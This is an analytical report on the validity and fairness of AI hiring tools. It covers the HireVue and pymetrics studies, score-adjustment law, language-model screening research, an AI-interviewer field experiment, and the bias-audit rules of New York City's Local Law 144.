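| β | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap in scores, in standard deviations | Over-prediction of Black teachers' ratings, in standard deviations |
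|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

If scores follow bell curves with equal spread and the cut-off passes the top 20% of white applicants, a gap of 0.62 gives Black applicants an impact ratio of about 0.36. With a gap of 0.05, the ratio is about 0.94. The penalty also worked better than deleting the inputs that contributed most to the gaps. Deleting 4,000 of them left a gap of 0.07 but cut the correlation to 0.42.

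The last column shows the conflict between equal selection and equal prediction in real data. White teachers' ratings were on average 0.44 standard deviations higher than Black teachers' ratings. As the gap between the two groups' model scores narrowed and the ratings stayed the same, over-prediction grew. Rottman and colleagues say that this is desirable if the gap in ratings comes from biased measurement, and less so if it reflects real performance. They can't tell which from their data, because the only measure of performance was a single rating of how good an instructor seemed. The fall in correlation from 0.56 to 0.48 is equally hard to interpret, because some of the lost correlation may have come from copying the raters' prejudices.

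The study has other weaknesses. HireVue's software estimated each applicant's race from a name and a video still, with a reported accuracy of 87%, and the correlations cover only people the organisation had hired. The pattern in the table is still useful. The early steps to narrow the gap reduce validity only slightly, while later steps reduce it more and narrow the gap less.

### The pymetrics audit

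A few years earlier, the hiring-test company pymetrics had built the four-fifths rule into how it chose its models. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe this process and their summer 2020 audit of it.

Typically, 50 to 100 of a client's high-performing employees played twelve short computer games. The company trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of other players, chosen to resemble likely applicants. It then tested the model on a separate set of more than 10,000 players who had given their sex and race. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, with the cut-off at either the 50th or the 70th percentile, the company looked for another model. If it found no model that was fair by this rule and accurate enough, it did not release one.

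The auditors, from Northeastern University, read the source code and tried unsuccessfully to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data from an imaginary client. They confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs and that the code calculated the ratios correctly. They also found that nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review, which the auditors thought reasonable.

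Pymetrics passed, but the audit had a narrow scope. The company and the auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, although Wilson and colleagues note that other researchers had shown that some fairness goals are mathematically incompatible. The audit also left out combinations of race and sex. Above all, the auditors did not examine whether the games measured any ability or whether that ability mattered for the job, questions they did not feel qualified to judge as computer scientists. Pymetrics showed them its validation results in a confidential presentation, and the auditors urged the company to publish those results.

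This design raised a serious validity question. A model that separates a firm's best employees from people outside the firm may learn what makes those employees good at the job, but it may also learn what the firm's employees have in common regardless of how well they perform, such as their age or education.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before seeing the findings, and four of the eight authors worked for the company. The auditors say, however, that pymetrics staff did not write or alter the methods or results. The audit is good evidence that the software did what pymetrics said it did, but it provides no evidence about whether employers should have trusted the scores.

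### The ban on adjusting scores

The simplest way to close a gap is to treat the groups' scores differently, but US law forbids this. Before 1991, some users of aptitude tests graded people of different races by different standards, for instance by ranking each applicant only against others of the same race. This practice is called race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

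The ban also rules out the obvious statistical remedy for differential prediction. If two groups have different regression lines, a separate equation for each would predict performance more accurately. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a city where a written exam predicts success for white firefighters and a field test predicts it for others. The city may not weight the two tests differently by race, however good its data. Courts have made an exception for physical tests, allowing an employer to require 30 push-ups of men and 14 of women.

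Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers a penalty like HireVue's. Rottman and colleagues believe that their method is lawful because race affects only the training. The finished model scores everyone by the same formula, without using anyone's race. King and Wang (2024) similarly argue that an employer may constrain how an algorithm analyses its training data, provided the employer does not constrain the selections themselves. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) praises disparate impact law for encouraging developers to adjust training data and models in this way, and calls disparate impact liability "entirely different from affirmative action".

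Bent is less certain and asks whether a machine-learning model counts as an employment-related test at all. He reports that scholars disagreed about whether *Ricci* threatens such methods, though few had considered the question. The Office of Legal Counsel has since taken the position that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, many of these methods would be intentional discrimination, including a penalty on the gap between Black and white scores, because its purpose is to alter that balance.

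The wording of the ban fits race-norming much better than it fits training with a penalty. Race-norming changes a person's score because of that person's race, whereas a penalty changes the formula for everyone. An employer would also be in a stronger position if the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. In the HireVue study, setting β to 0.3 cut the Black–white gap by a third, and the loss of validity was too small to be statistically significant. An employer that chose this model before scoring anyone could say that it had found an equally good test with less adverse impact, which is what disparate impact law asks employers to adopt. That claim would be harder to make for the model with β at 100.

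## Do AI hiring tools meet the standards of test validation?

Professional standards for selection tests apply to software too, but few AI hiring tools are backed by published evidence that would meet them. The best evidence is for programs that score recorded interviews. Their scores correlate modestly with job performance. Researchers who study language models have mostly checked whether the models detect missing qualifications on a résumé or match the ratings of human raters. Neither check shows whether the people a model ranks higher do the job better.

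In 2023 SIOP, the psychologists' society that publishes the *Principles*, released *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection*. SIOP holds these assessments to the same standards as any other selection test. Their scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when an applicant retakes the assessment, and be fair to different groups. Employers should use the tools appropriately, and developers should document their decisions in enough detail for an auditor to check them. Personnel psychologists have long applied these standards to paper tests, but the standards are harder to meet when a model learns its scoring from data.

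### Fitting scores to past data

A learned model, like any scoring rule fitted to data, nearly always predicts less accurately for new people than for those it was fitted to. Suppose the call-centre company uses ordinary regression to predict the performance ratings of 500 agents from 50 features of a recorded interview, and the resulting score correlates at 0.45 with those ratings. Among new agents, the expected correlation is only about 0.25.

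HireVue's model for teaching jobs had more inputs than there were people with performance ratings. In that situation, ordinary regression can usually reproduce every rating exactly, even if the inputs are meaningless. HireVue's penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting but doesn't remove it.

The usual remedy is cross-validation on a fresh sample, but developers can spoil this test by repeating it on the same sample. If a developer tries 50 worthless models on the same 100 agents and reports only the best result, the correlation will typically be about 0.22. The company should keep one sample for a single final test. Using a sample from a later year or another employer makes the test harder, because it also checks whether the patterns hold at other times or workplaces.

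### Learning from past decisions

A model can also learn from features that have no clear connection to the work. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) analysed transcripts of human recruiters' interviews for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants with a richer vocabulary were more likely to get an offer, while those who asked more questions or often signalled agreement with brief sounds such as "uh-huh" were less likely to.

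A model trained on these recruiters' decisions would probably mark applicants down for asking questions. That could be justified, since someone who struggles with English may need to ask for clarification. But the pattern shows only what recruiters preferred, and curious applicants may make good agents.

One remedy is to use only inputs that a job analysis supports. According to SHRM's *Employers Fear Using AI Candidate Assessments*, some vendors analyse only the words applicants use in interviews. A psychologist can then check whether the words that raise a score relate to the skill the score is meant to measure. This is much harder with a large language model, which has no short list of weighted words to inspect, so the psychologist has to vary the input and see how the score changes.

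The outcomes used in training, which developers call labels, are a separate problem. Zhao and Wei point out that behavioural records mix up whether an applicant was qualified, whether either side was interested, and whether the recruiter saw the application. If a ranker puts an applicant on the tenth page and nobody opens her résumé, a later model may learn from the missing click that people like her are poor candidates.

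A model that accurately copies recruiters' judgments is not necessarily valid. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.70 with those judgments, which in turn correlate at 0.19 with job performance (the revised average for unstructured interviews). If the model has picked up nothing else about performance, its scores will correlate with performance at about 0.13. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.83. A model may predict performance better than the recruiters it imitates because it applies their usual preferences more consistently, but checking this requires performance data.

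An employer can avoid copying past decisions by training and testing the model on what happened after people were hired. These data leave out everyone the employer rejected. The call-centre company could learn about them by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random and following their progress. Zhao and Wei also recommend limiting each claim to what the developer has measured.

### Updates after the study

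A validation study applies to the version of the tool the researchers tested. Vendors can change a model at any time, and two models with nearly the same name can score people quite differently.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports a test of nine language models on ten sample answers to common interview questions, taken from a popular online guide. The models rated each answer on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro was 0.25, lower than for some pairs of models from different companies. With only ten answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.76. Even so, an employer can't assume that a better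 model from the same company will rank applicants in the same order.

The documentation that SIOP recommends should therefore include the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and the date of every change. Employers could also ask vendors to use one version throughout a hiring round, so that the model scores applicants for the same job in the same way.

Checking that old and new scores are similar is not enough, because the small part of the scores that changed might be the part that predicted performance. If the old version had a validity coefficient of 0.30 and the new scores correlate at 0.95 with the old ones, the new coefficient will probably be close to 0.29, but it could in theory be anywhere from about zero to 0.58.

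AI hiring tools are easier to revalidate than older tests. If the call-centre company kept the transcripts and performance ratings from its original study, it could run the new version on the same transcripts and calculate a new validity coefficient in a day. With a new paper test, it would have to bring the agents back to take it. The company would need to check that the vendor had not trained the new version on those transcripts and ratings.

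### Different scores for the same application

A language model may give the same application a different score if it is run again, whereas re-marking a multiple-choice test with an answer key gives the same result.

Webster had chatbots rate the same résumés three times and measured the agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the repeated scores are identical. Most models reached at least 0.75, and three reached 0.90 or more. Two did poorly, including the fast version of Grok, which had shown no detectable bias. Some models kept the résumés in much the same order even when the scores moved up or down. Such shifts harm applicants less when an employer ranks them than when it uses a fixed pass mark.

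Even when a tool's reliability is respectable, chance affects many applicants' results. If reliability is 0.75, scores follow a bell curve, and the employer passes the top half, about 23% of applicants would get a different result on a second scoring.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* reported lower intraclass correlations, from 0.16 to 0.85, and only GPT-5.4-pro exceeded 0.75. A low correlation can mean either that a model's repeated scores for the same applicant vary widely or that it rates all applicants alike, because the measure compares the differences between applicants with the differences between repeated scores for one applicant. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was only 0.34, and its average ratings for the ten answers hardly differed. The answers all came from one guide and may have been of similar quality, so they were a poor test of whether models can tell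 applicants apart.

The preprint also proposes a checklist of five minimum reliability requirements for models that score interviews. No model met all five, and GPT-5.4-mini came closest, with four. A model that gives nearly every answer the same rating can do well on a consistency test and still be useless for choosing between applicants.

Averaging repeated scores can reduce random error. If one score has a reliability of 0.34, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.72. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not always eliminate the variation. In the interview test, many ratings still varied at zero or the lowest available setting.

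Averaging repeated scores does not help when a model responds consistently to something irrelevant. In 2022 Rhea and colleagues audited the personality-prediction systems Humantic AI and Crystal. They found that Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores when they submitted it as a PDF and as plain text. If the file format distorted an applicant's score, scoring the same file again would repeat the error.

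*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a similar test for language models. The test changes how a résumé presents the applicant's qualifications, without changing the qualifications, and checks whether the screening decision changes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was the best of the language models at identifying the stronger résumé, with a score of 0.78. Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, was worse at this than BM25, a much older method based on matching words. Models that were better at identifying the stronger résumé were not necessarily better at ignoring changes in presentation.

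An employer can run this kind of test without performance data. It could submit a hundred real résumés in two file formats, or with the sections in a different order, and count how many decisions changed. Unstable results would be a good reason not to use the tool, though stability alone would not establish validity.

### When applicants use AI

Applicants can use AI to write their résumés and interview answers, which may change what a score measures. Suppose the call-centre company validated its score on answers that people wrote themselves. It now has 200 applicants, and 100 of them use a chatbot whose polished answers all score about 90. If hardly anyone else scores that high, nearly all of the 40 interview places will go to chatbot users, and the company can't use the score to tell which of them would make good agents.

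Using AI well could be a useful skill in some jobs. An employer that wants to measure this skill should say so and check that it predicts job performance, because a study of unaided writing does not show that.

Language models may also prefer text that they wrote themselves. To guard against this, Castleman and colleagues created their test résumés with both Gemini and Claude. Neither model was consistently better at judging the résumés it had written. This is a little reassuring, but the study compared only AI-written résumés, so it doesn't show how a model would treat an applicant who wrote her own.

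Live interviews with follow-up questions make it harder for applicants to rely on prepared text, although Jabarian and Henkel list reading from a script and repeating buzzwords among the problems an AI interviewer has to handle. An employer could also give finalists a short supervised exercise and compare the results with their earlier answers. Whatever it does to limit AI use, it should repeat its validation study with recent applicants, because earlier applicants may have written their answers under very different conditions.

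### Scores from recorded interviews

Psychologists studied automated interview scoring before they studied language models. In an early example, *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2022), Hickman, Bosch and colleagues used 1,073 mock video interviews, in three separate samples, to train models that estimated five broad personality traits from people's words, voices and visible behaviour. They tested the models within each sample and on the other samples, so the results did not depend only on the people used for training.

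Results for automated video interviews depended on what the models learned to predict. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* describes some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' ratings of personality. Agreement with people's descriptions of themselves was weak. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, reports correlations ranging from 0.07 for conscientiousness to 0.29 for emotional stability.

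Self-descriptions are an imperfect standard, and human interviewers don't agree closely with them either. In the study of human-led interviews that Sylvara and colleagues built on, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. But a correlation of 0.07 is a poor basis for telling an employer that an applicant is conscientious. Mock interviews also don't show how the models would work with people who badly want a job.

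The strongest evidence comes from Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Several of them worked for HireVue. They built models meant to score competencies, or broad work-related skills, across jobs and employers. In samples from five organisations, the scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of performance, without statistical corrections.

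If those measures were about as reliable as supervisors' ratings usually are, correcting for their unreliability would raise the coefficient to between 0.31 and 0.33. That is clearly above the revised average of 0.19 for unstructured interviews and below the 0.42 for structured ones, though the revised averages also include some corrections for range restriction. A correlation of this size could be valuable to a large employer, because the software can score far more applicants than trained interviewers could.

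The evidence that the models measure separate competencies is weaker. Their scores correlated at 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency, but scores for different competencies also correlated at 0.58. The scores therefore seem to largely reflect a general impression of the applicant. An employer could reasonably use them to compare applicants overall, but should be wary of concluding from them that someone is strong in teamwork and weak in problem-solving.

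The average test–retest correlation was 0.72. With a cut-off at the median, about a quarter of people would get a different result the second time. The software doesn't cause all of these differences, since people may give better or worse answers when they repeat an interview.

HireVue's model for teachers had a much higher correlation with performance (0.56), but its developers had trained it on performance ratings from the same organisation. The average of 0.24 is a better guide to what a new employer can expect from a general-purpose interview score.

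### Language models against job performance

Castleman and colleagues carried out one of the more careful tests of language models as résumé screeners. They used 186 real job advertisements to create pairs of stronger and weaker résumés that differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. A model could choose one résumé or decline to choose. The table shows how often four of the nine models correctly chose the stronger one. A range means the results differed between résumés written with Claude and those written with Gemini.

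| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

In most of the errors, the model failed to choose a résumé. For the median model, only 7% of errors involved picking the weaker résumé. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, which picked the weaker résumé in 65% of its errors. Declining to choose is fairly harmless if a person then reads both résumés, but many hiring systems need a complete ranking.

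Some models also gave unfounded reasons for their choices. When two résumés were equally strong, a model would sometimes choose one and cite its "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. An employer should not treat a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached a score.

The models' average success rate was nine percentage points lower on anonymised real résumés from an online forum. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher. Even a near-perfect result would not show that the advertised qualifications matter for the job, or that the résumé is true.

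Other researchers have used human or machine judgments as the standard. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compares models' scores for interview transcripts with the average ratings of three human evaluators on qualities such as fluency, politeness and relevance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now very old, agreed with the evaluators more closely than the other models did. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) uses three language models instead of recruiters to judge which résumés are good. The models' final judgments differed on 39% of résumés. This may imitate disagreement among recruiters, as the paper intends, but it can't show which model is right.

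Sylvara and colleagues came closer to studying job performance. A chatbot interviewed 130 students and 88 working adults by text, and a language model estimated their personality from the answers. The model's scores were about as good as human ratings, but scores for different traits overlapped substantially, as they did for HireVue's competencies. The model's scores also helped predict how often people did helpful things at work beyond their formal duties, even after accounting for people's own descriptions of their personality.

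Participants reported their own behaviour at work, which is a weakness because people who present themselves well in an interview may also do so in a survey. That would produce a correlation even if they were no more helpful than anyone else. Participants also gave the chatbot much shorter answers than people gave human interviewers in earlier research, so the model had less to score.

None of these studies compared the models' scores with supervisors' ratings, output or retention, nor did Webster's study, the test of nine models on interview answers, or the study of how résumés present qualifications. Of these seven recent studies of language models scoring applicants, Sylvara and colleagues used self-reports, *Towards Smarter Hiring* used only agreement with human raters, and the other five used constructed résumés, other language models or repeated scores. Research on other uses of machine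 learning in hiring has had better performance data, so the lack of such comparisons here may partly reflect how new language models are.

An employer could fill this gap fairly quickly. If it has kept the original applications of several hundred current and former employees, it can have a language model score them and compare the scores with the employees' later performance. The study would leave out rejected applicants, so the employer would have to consider range restriction. It would also need to remove any notes that recruiters or managers added after hiring. The study would still provide much better evidence than asking recruiters whether they agree with the scores.

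### An experiment with an AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel studied a different use of AI, in which software conducts interviews and people judge them. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

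The AI followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Every applicant who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
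| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after a month. People who started the job were equally likely to stay for a month in both groups (last row of the table, calculated from the published counts), so the increase in people still employed after a month came from more people getting offers and starting work.

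This is a good result for the firm, which filled more jobs from the same number of applicants without losing new employees any faster. Nearly half of the recruiters who answered a survey had expected AI interviews to lower retention. The experiment is also well designed, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI interviewer happened to get better applicants. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with PSG Global Solutions after the study ended, but the firm had no role in the analysis.

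The experiment does not validate an AI score, because the AI interviewer didn't score anyone. An offer shows only that a recruiter thought an applicant was good enough. Starting the job depends partly on medical and other checks, and on whether the applicant turns up for training. Retention can be a proper criterion for validation, but a validation study would compare people with high and low scores, and this experiment compares two interview methods.

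A researcher could validate the recruiters' ratings by checking whether employees rated 3 stayed longer or worked better than employees rated 2. Jabarian and Henkel instead tested whether the ratings predicted offers. In human-led interviews, each extra point was associated with a chance of an offer about 25 percentage points higher. This confirms that recruiters acted on their ratings, but doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

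The evidence on performance has the same limitation. In each group, the employer initiated about 41% of departures, mainly because of absences or failed performance checks. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that AI interviews did not reduce the productivity of the people hired. Two groups of employees can be equally productive even if interview ratings do not predict productivity.

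The experiment suggests how AI could make interview ratings more valid. Half of the AI interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones on average, so asking applicants more of the same questions should help. But the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They rated those interviews higher, but relied less on the ratings and more on the language test when making offers. Some of the increase in offers may therefore reflect a change in how recruiters judged people.

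The firm did use one automated score to reject applicants, an "engagement score" based on how much detail online applicants had given. The firm screened out anyone who scored below a threshold. This screening is the part of the process that most resembles the AI hiring tools that employers need to validate, but it happened before the random assignment, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the score predicts anything.

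### What vendors publish

Some vendors publish summary figures. HireVue says that its interview scores correlate at 0.25 to 0.49 with job-related outcomes, and at 0.55 to 0.74 with trained evaluators' ratings of the same competencies. Liff and colleagues found an average of 0.24 across five organisations, just below the first range. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since they may cover different models or outcomes, but an employer should not expect a correlation near 0.49 without seeing the study behind it.

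HireVue also reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 between its cognitive games and an established test of cognitive ability. This is useful evidence that the games measure cognitive ability, but it doesn't show how well they predict performance in any particular job.

Sample size can also seem more informative than it is. Talent Select AI, which infers personality and motivation from the words people use in interviews, told SHRM it had done a validation study with 66,000 participants. A study that large can estimate a correlation very precisely, but the correlation might be small, or might be with a personality questionnaire rather than job performance. Pymetrics showed its auditors validation results in confidence, so applicants and outside researchers can't check them.

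According to the CHRO Association's *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, organisations often lack the expertise to vet AI tools, so they trust the vendor and look at what other employers are doing, neither of which counts as evidence under the Uniform Guidelines. An employer without a staff psychologist could still ask the vendor what sample, job and performance measure each validation study used, what the uncorrected coefficient was, and whether the model has changed since.

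## What does New York City's bias audit measure?

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), passed in November of that year, requires yearly bias audits of certain AI hiring tools. The law is only four pages long, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, supplied most of the detail in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), after two drafts and two public hearings. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. DCWP had postponed it twice, according to Crowell's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law* (2023), a law firm's note to clients.

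### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use this output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On a broad reading, that phrase could cover any score a recruiter glances at. DCWP's rules limit it to three uses:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
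- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The call-centre company invites everyone who scores 70 or more, so the law covers its model. The company could probably avoid the law by adding the model's score to a typing test score and years of experience, with equal weights, because no criterion would then formally outweigh the others. But if the three are unrelated and the model's scores vary four times as widely as the other two, the model would account for almost nine-tenths of the variation in the total, and so would still determine most outcomes.

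A tool's use is harder to classify when a recruiter reads its score alongside the résumé without fixed weights. Employers decide how to classify their own use, and the law doesn't require them to get the city's approval first.

DCWP's first draft of the rules, from September 2022, narrowed the definition by restricting some of the law's broader wording, according to Mondaq's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law*. DCWP changed the definition again in December to give it "greater focus". Many of the comments at the January 2023 hearing were about the narrowed definition, according to Crowell's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). The final rule widened the description of machine learning but kept a narrow list of uses.

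Under that description, a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and their weights to make a prediction or classification more accurate. A biodata questionnaire with weights fitted to past performance would seem to qualify, while one that a psychologist scored by judgment would not. The rules also leave out software that only transcribes or translates, although a transcription error could lower an applicant's score later.

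According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law applies to jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies located in the city. It covers tools used for early screening, even if a person makes the final choice. But it covers only people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer needs no audit for software that searches a résumé bank or decides whom to invite to apply. For the same reason, a tool that never shows a job to women would need no audit.

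### What an employer has to do

Before using a covered tool, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for, or have a financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) doesn't approve auditors, and its rules don't require them to have training in statistics or psychology. A vendor may commission the audit and pass the results to its customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit is done.

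The yearly deadline does not depend on when the tool is updated. Neither the law nor the rules specify whether a model that the vendor has retrained is still the same tool, so an employer could rely on an audit done eleven months ago, before the model was retrained.

The employer then publishes a summary in the employment section of its website, or links to one. It contains:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool;
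- the source of the data and an explanation of it;
- the number of applicants in each group, with the group's selection or scoring rate and its impact ratio;
- the number of people whom the auditor left out because their sex, race or ethnicity was unknown.

The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it on them. They don't have to notify applicants who live elsewhere. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, and once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for a new job on the day it posts the job. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, if one is available, but the rules don't require the employer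 to offer an alternative. Employers must also disclose what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long they keep them, either online or within 30 days of a written request.

Fines are small, at most $500 for each violation on the first day and $500 to $1,500 for each one on later days. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so 30 days would cost at most $44,000. Failing to notify applicants could cost more. If the city counted one violation for each of the call-centre company's 200 applicants, all on the first day, the maximum would be $100,000.

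### The calculation for tools that select

For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. If a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

DCWP's example is a résumé screener that advances 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48% and 47%, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. The calculation excludes another 250 people, about 9% of the total, because their sex or race is unknown.

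The example has 14 combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, and only one, Native American women, has a ratio below 0.8. The tool advanced 7 of the 17 women in this group, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, and these women make up 0.7%. The summary must still give the auditor's reason for leaving it out and the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

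A minimum share is a poor way to deal with small numbers, and a minimum headcount would work better, because the amount of luck in a rate depends on how many people are in the group. Another of DCWP's examples has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor has to include them. But in an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000.

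### The calculation for tools that score

Many tools only score applicants, and the employer decides how to use the scores. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

DCWP first proposed comparing average scores, which would have made the ratio depend on the scoring scale. If two groups average 60 and 48, the ratio is 0.80. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the averages become 160 and 148 and the ratio rises to 0.93, although every applicant keeps the same place in the ranking. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the overall median avoids this problem, because adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change who is above the median.

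It creates another one when many people have the same score, as often happens with language models. Take a tool that rates applicants from 3 to 5:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 56 | 64 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |

The median score is 4. Only people who score 5 are above it, so the scoring rates are 14% and 6% and the ratio is 0.43. If the rules also counted people at the median, both rates would be 70% and the ratio would be 1. An employer that interviews everyone with a 4 or a 5 would therefore interview both groups at the same rate but still have to publish a ratio of 0.43.

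### Whose data go into the audit

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants or employees. The records can come from several employers, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

The rules set no minimum for that contribution, and DCWP says the employers need not have been filling similar jobs. For example, a vendor might pool data on 50,000 applicants, half from each of two groups. The call-centre company supplied 200 of them and advanced 28 of 100 from group A and 12 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.43. If the vendor's other customers advanced exactly half of each group, the pooled ratio rounds to 1.00, and the company can publish that figure as the audit of its tool.

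Pooling is useful for an employer with few applicants, because its own ratio would be mostly noise. Applicants would learn much more from the summary if it included the employer's own figures beside the pooled ones.

If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data from another source. DCWP has set no standard for either significance or test data. The phrase is confused, because significance is a property of a difference between groups, not of an audit. A large audit of a tool that treats everyone alike would usually find no significant difference, and it would still be a good audit. It would be better to check whether the confidence intervals around the ratios are narrow enough to be useful.

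Auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex from names or photographs, the way HireVue's software did in the study of teachers. This rule avoids errors in classifying people, but an employer that never asks applicants about race or sex may have to use test data, in which case its audit will describe people who never applied to it. The summary has to explain how the auditor obtained the test data and why historical data could not be used.

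### Why the median can hide a gap

Few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group scores above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the audit's impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants and 150 of them come from group A, the selection rates are 15% for group A and 5% for group B, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

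This can happen without anything odd in the data. It is enough for both groups' scores to follow bell curves with the same average, with group A's scores about 1.6 times as spread out as group B's. The gap then depends on how selective the employer is:

| Interviewed | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 400 | 254 | 146 | 0.57 |
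| Top 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Top 100 | 85 | 15 | 0.18 |

The audit always reports the first row. A model's scores might vary less for one group if the training data included few people like them and the model gives most of them a middling score.

Using the median as the cutoff can also exaggerate a gap between groups. If two groups' scores follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, the audit would report a ratio of 0.67, even if the employer rejects so few people that the ratio of its actual selection rates is above 0.8.

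The required calculation depends on the form of the output. If the call-centre company's vendor delivers a score from 0 to 100, the auditor must report scoring rates at the median. If the vendor builds in the pass mark of 70 and delivers "advance" or "reject", the auditor must report selection rates at 70. The second audit describes what happens to applicants much better, even though the model and the applicants are the same in both cases.

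### The alternatives from Filippi and colleagues

Four Holistic AI employees argue in *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone et al., 2023) that neither the average nor the median can reliably detect bias, because each reduces a distribution of scores to one point. They suggest calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and then summarising the results in one of two ways.

Let p be the share of applicants the employer rejects, from 0 to 1, and ratio(p) a group's impact ratio at that cut-off. Let π(p) be a weight for how likely the employer is to reject that share. Then, adding up over all values of p:

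AucDI = ∫ ratio(p) × π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫ [1 if ratio(p) ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0] × π(p) dp

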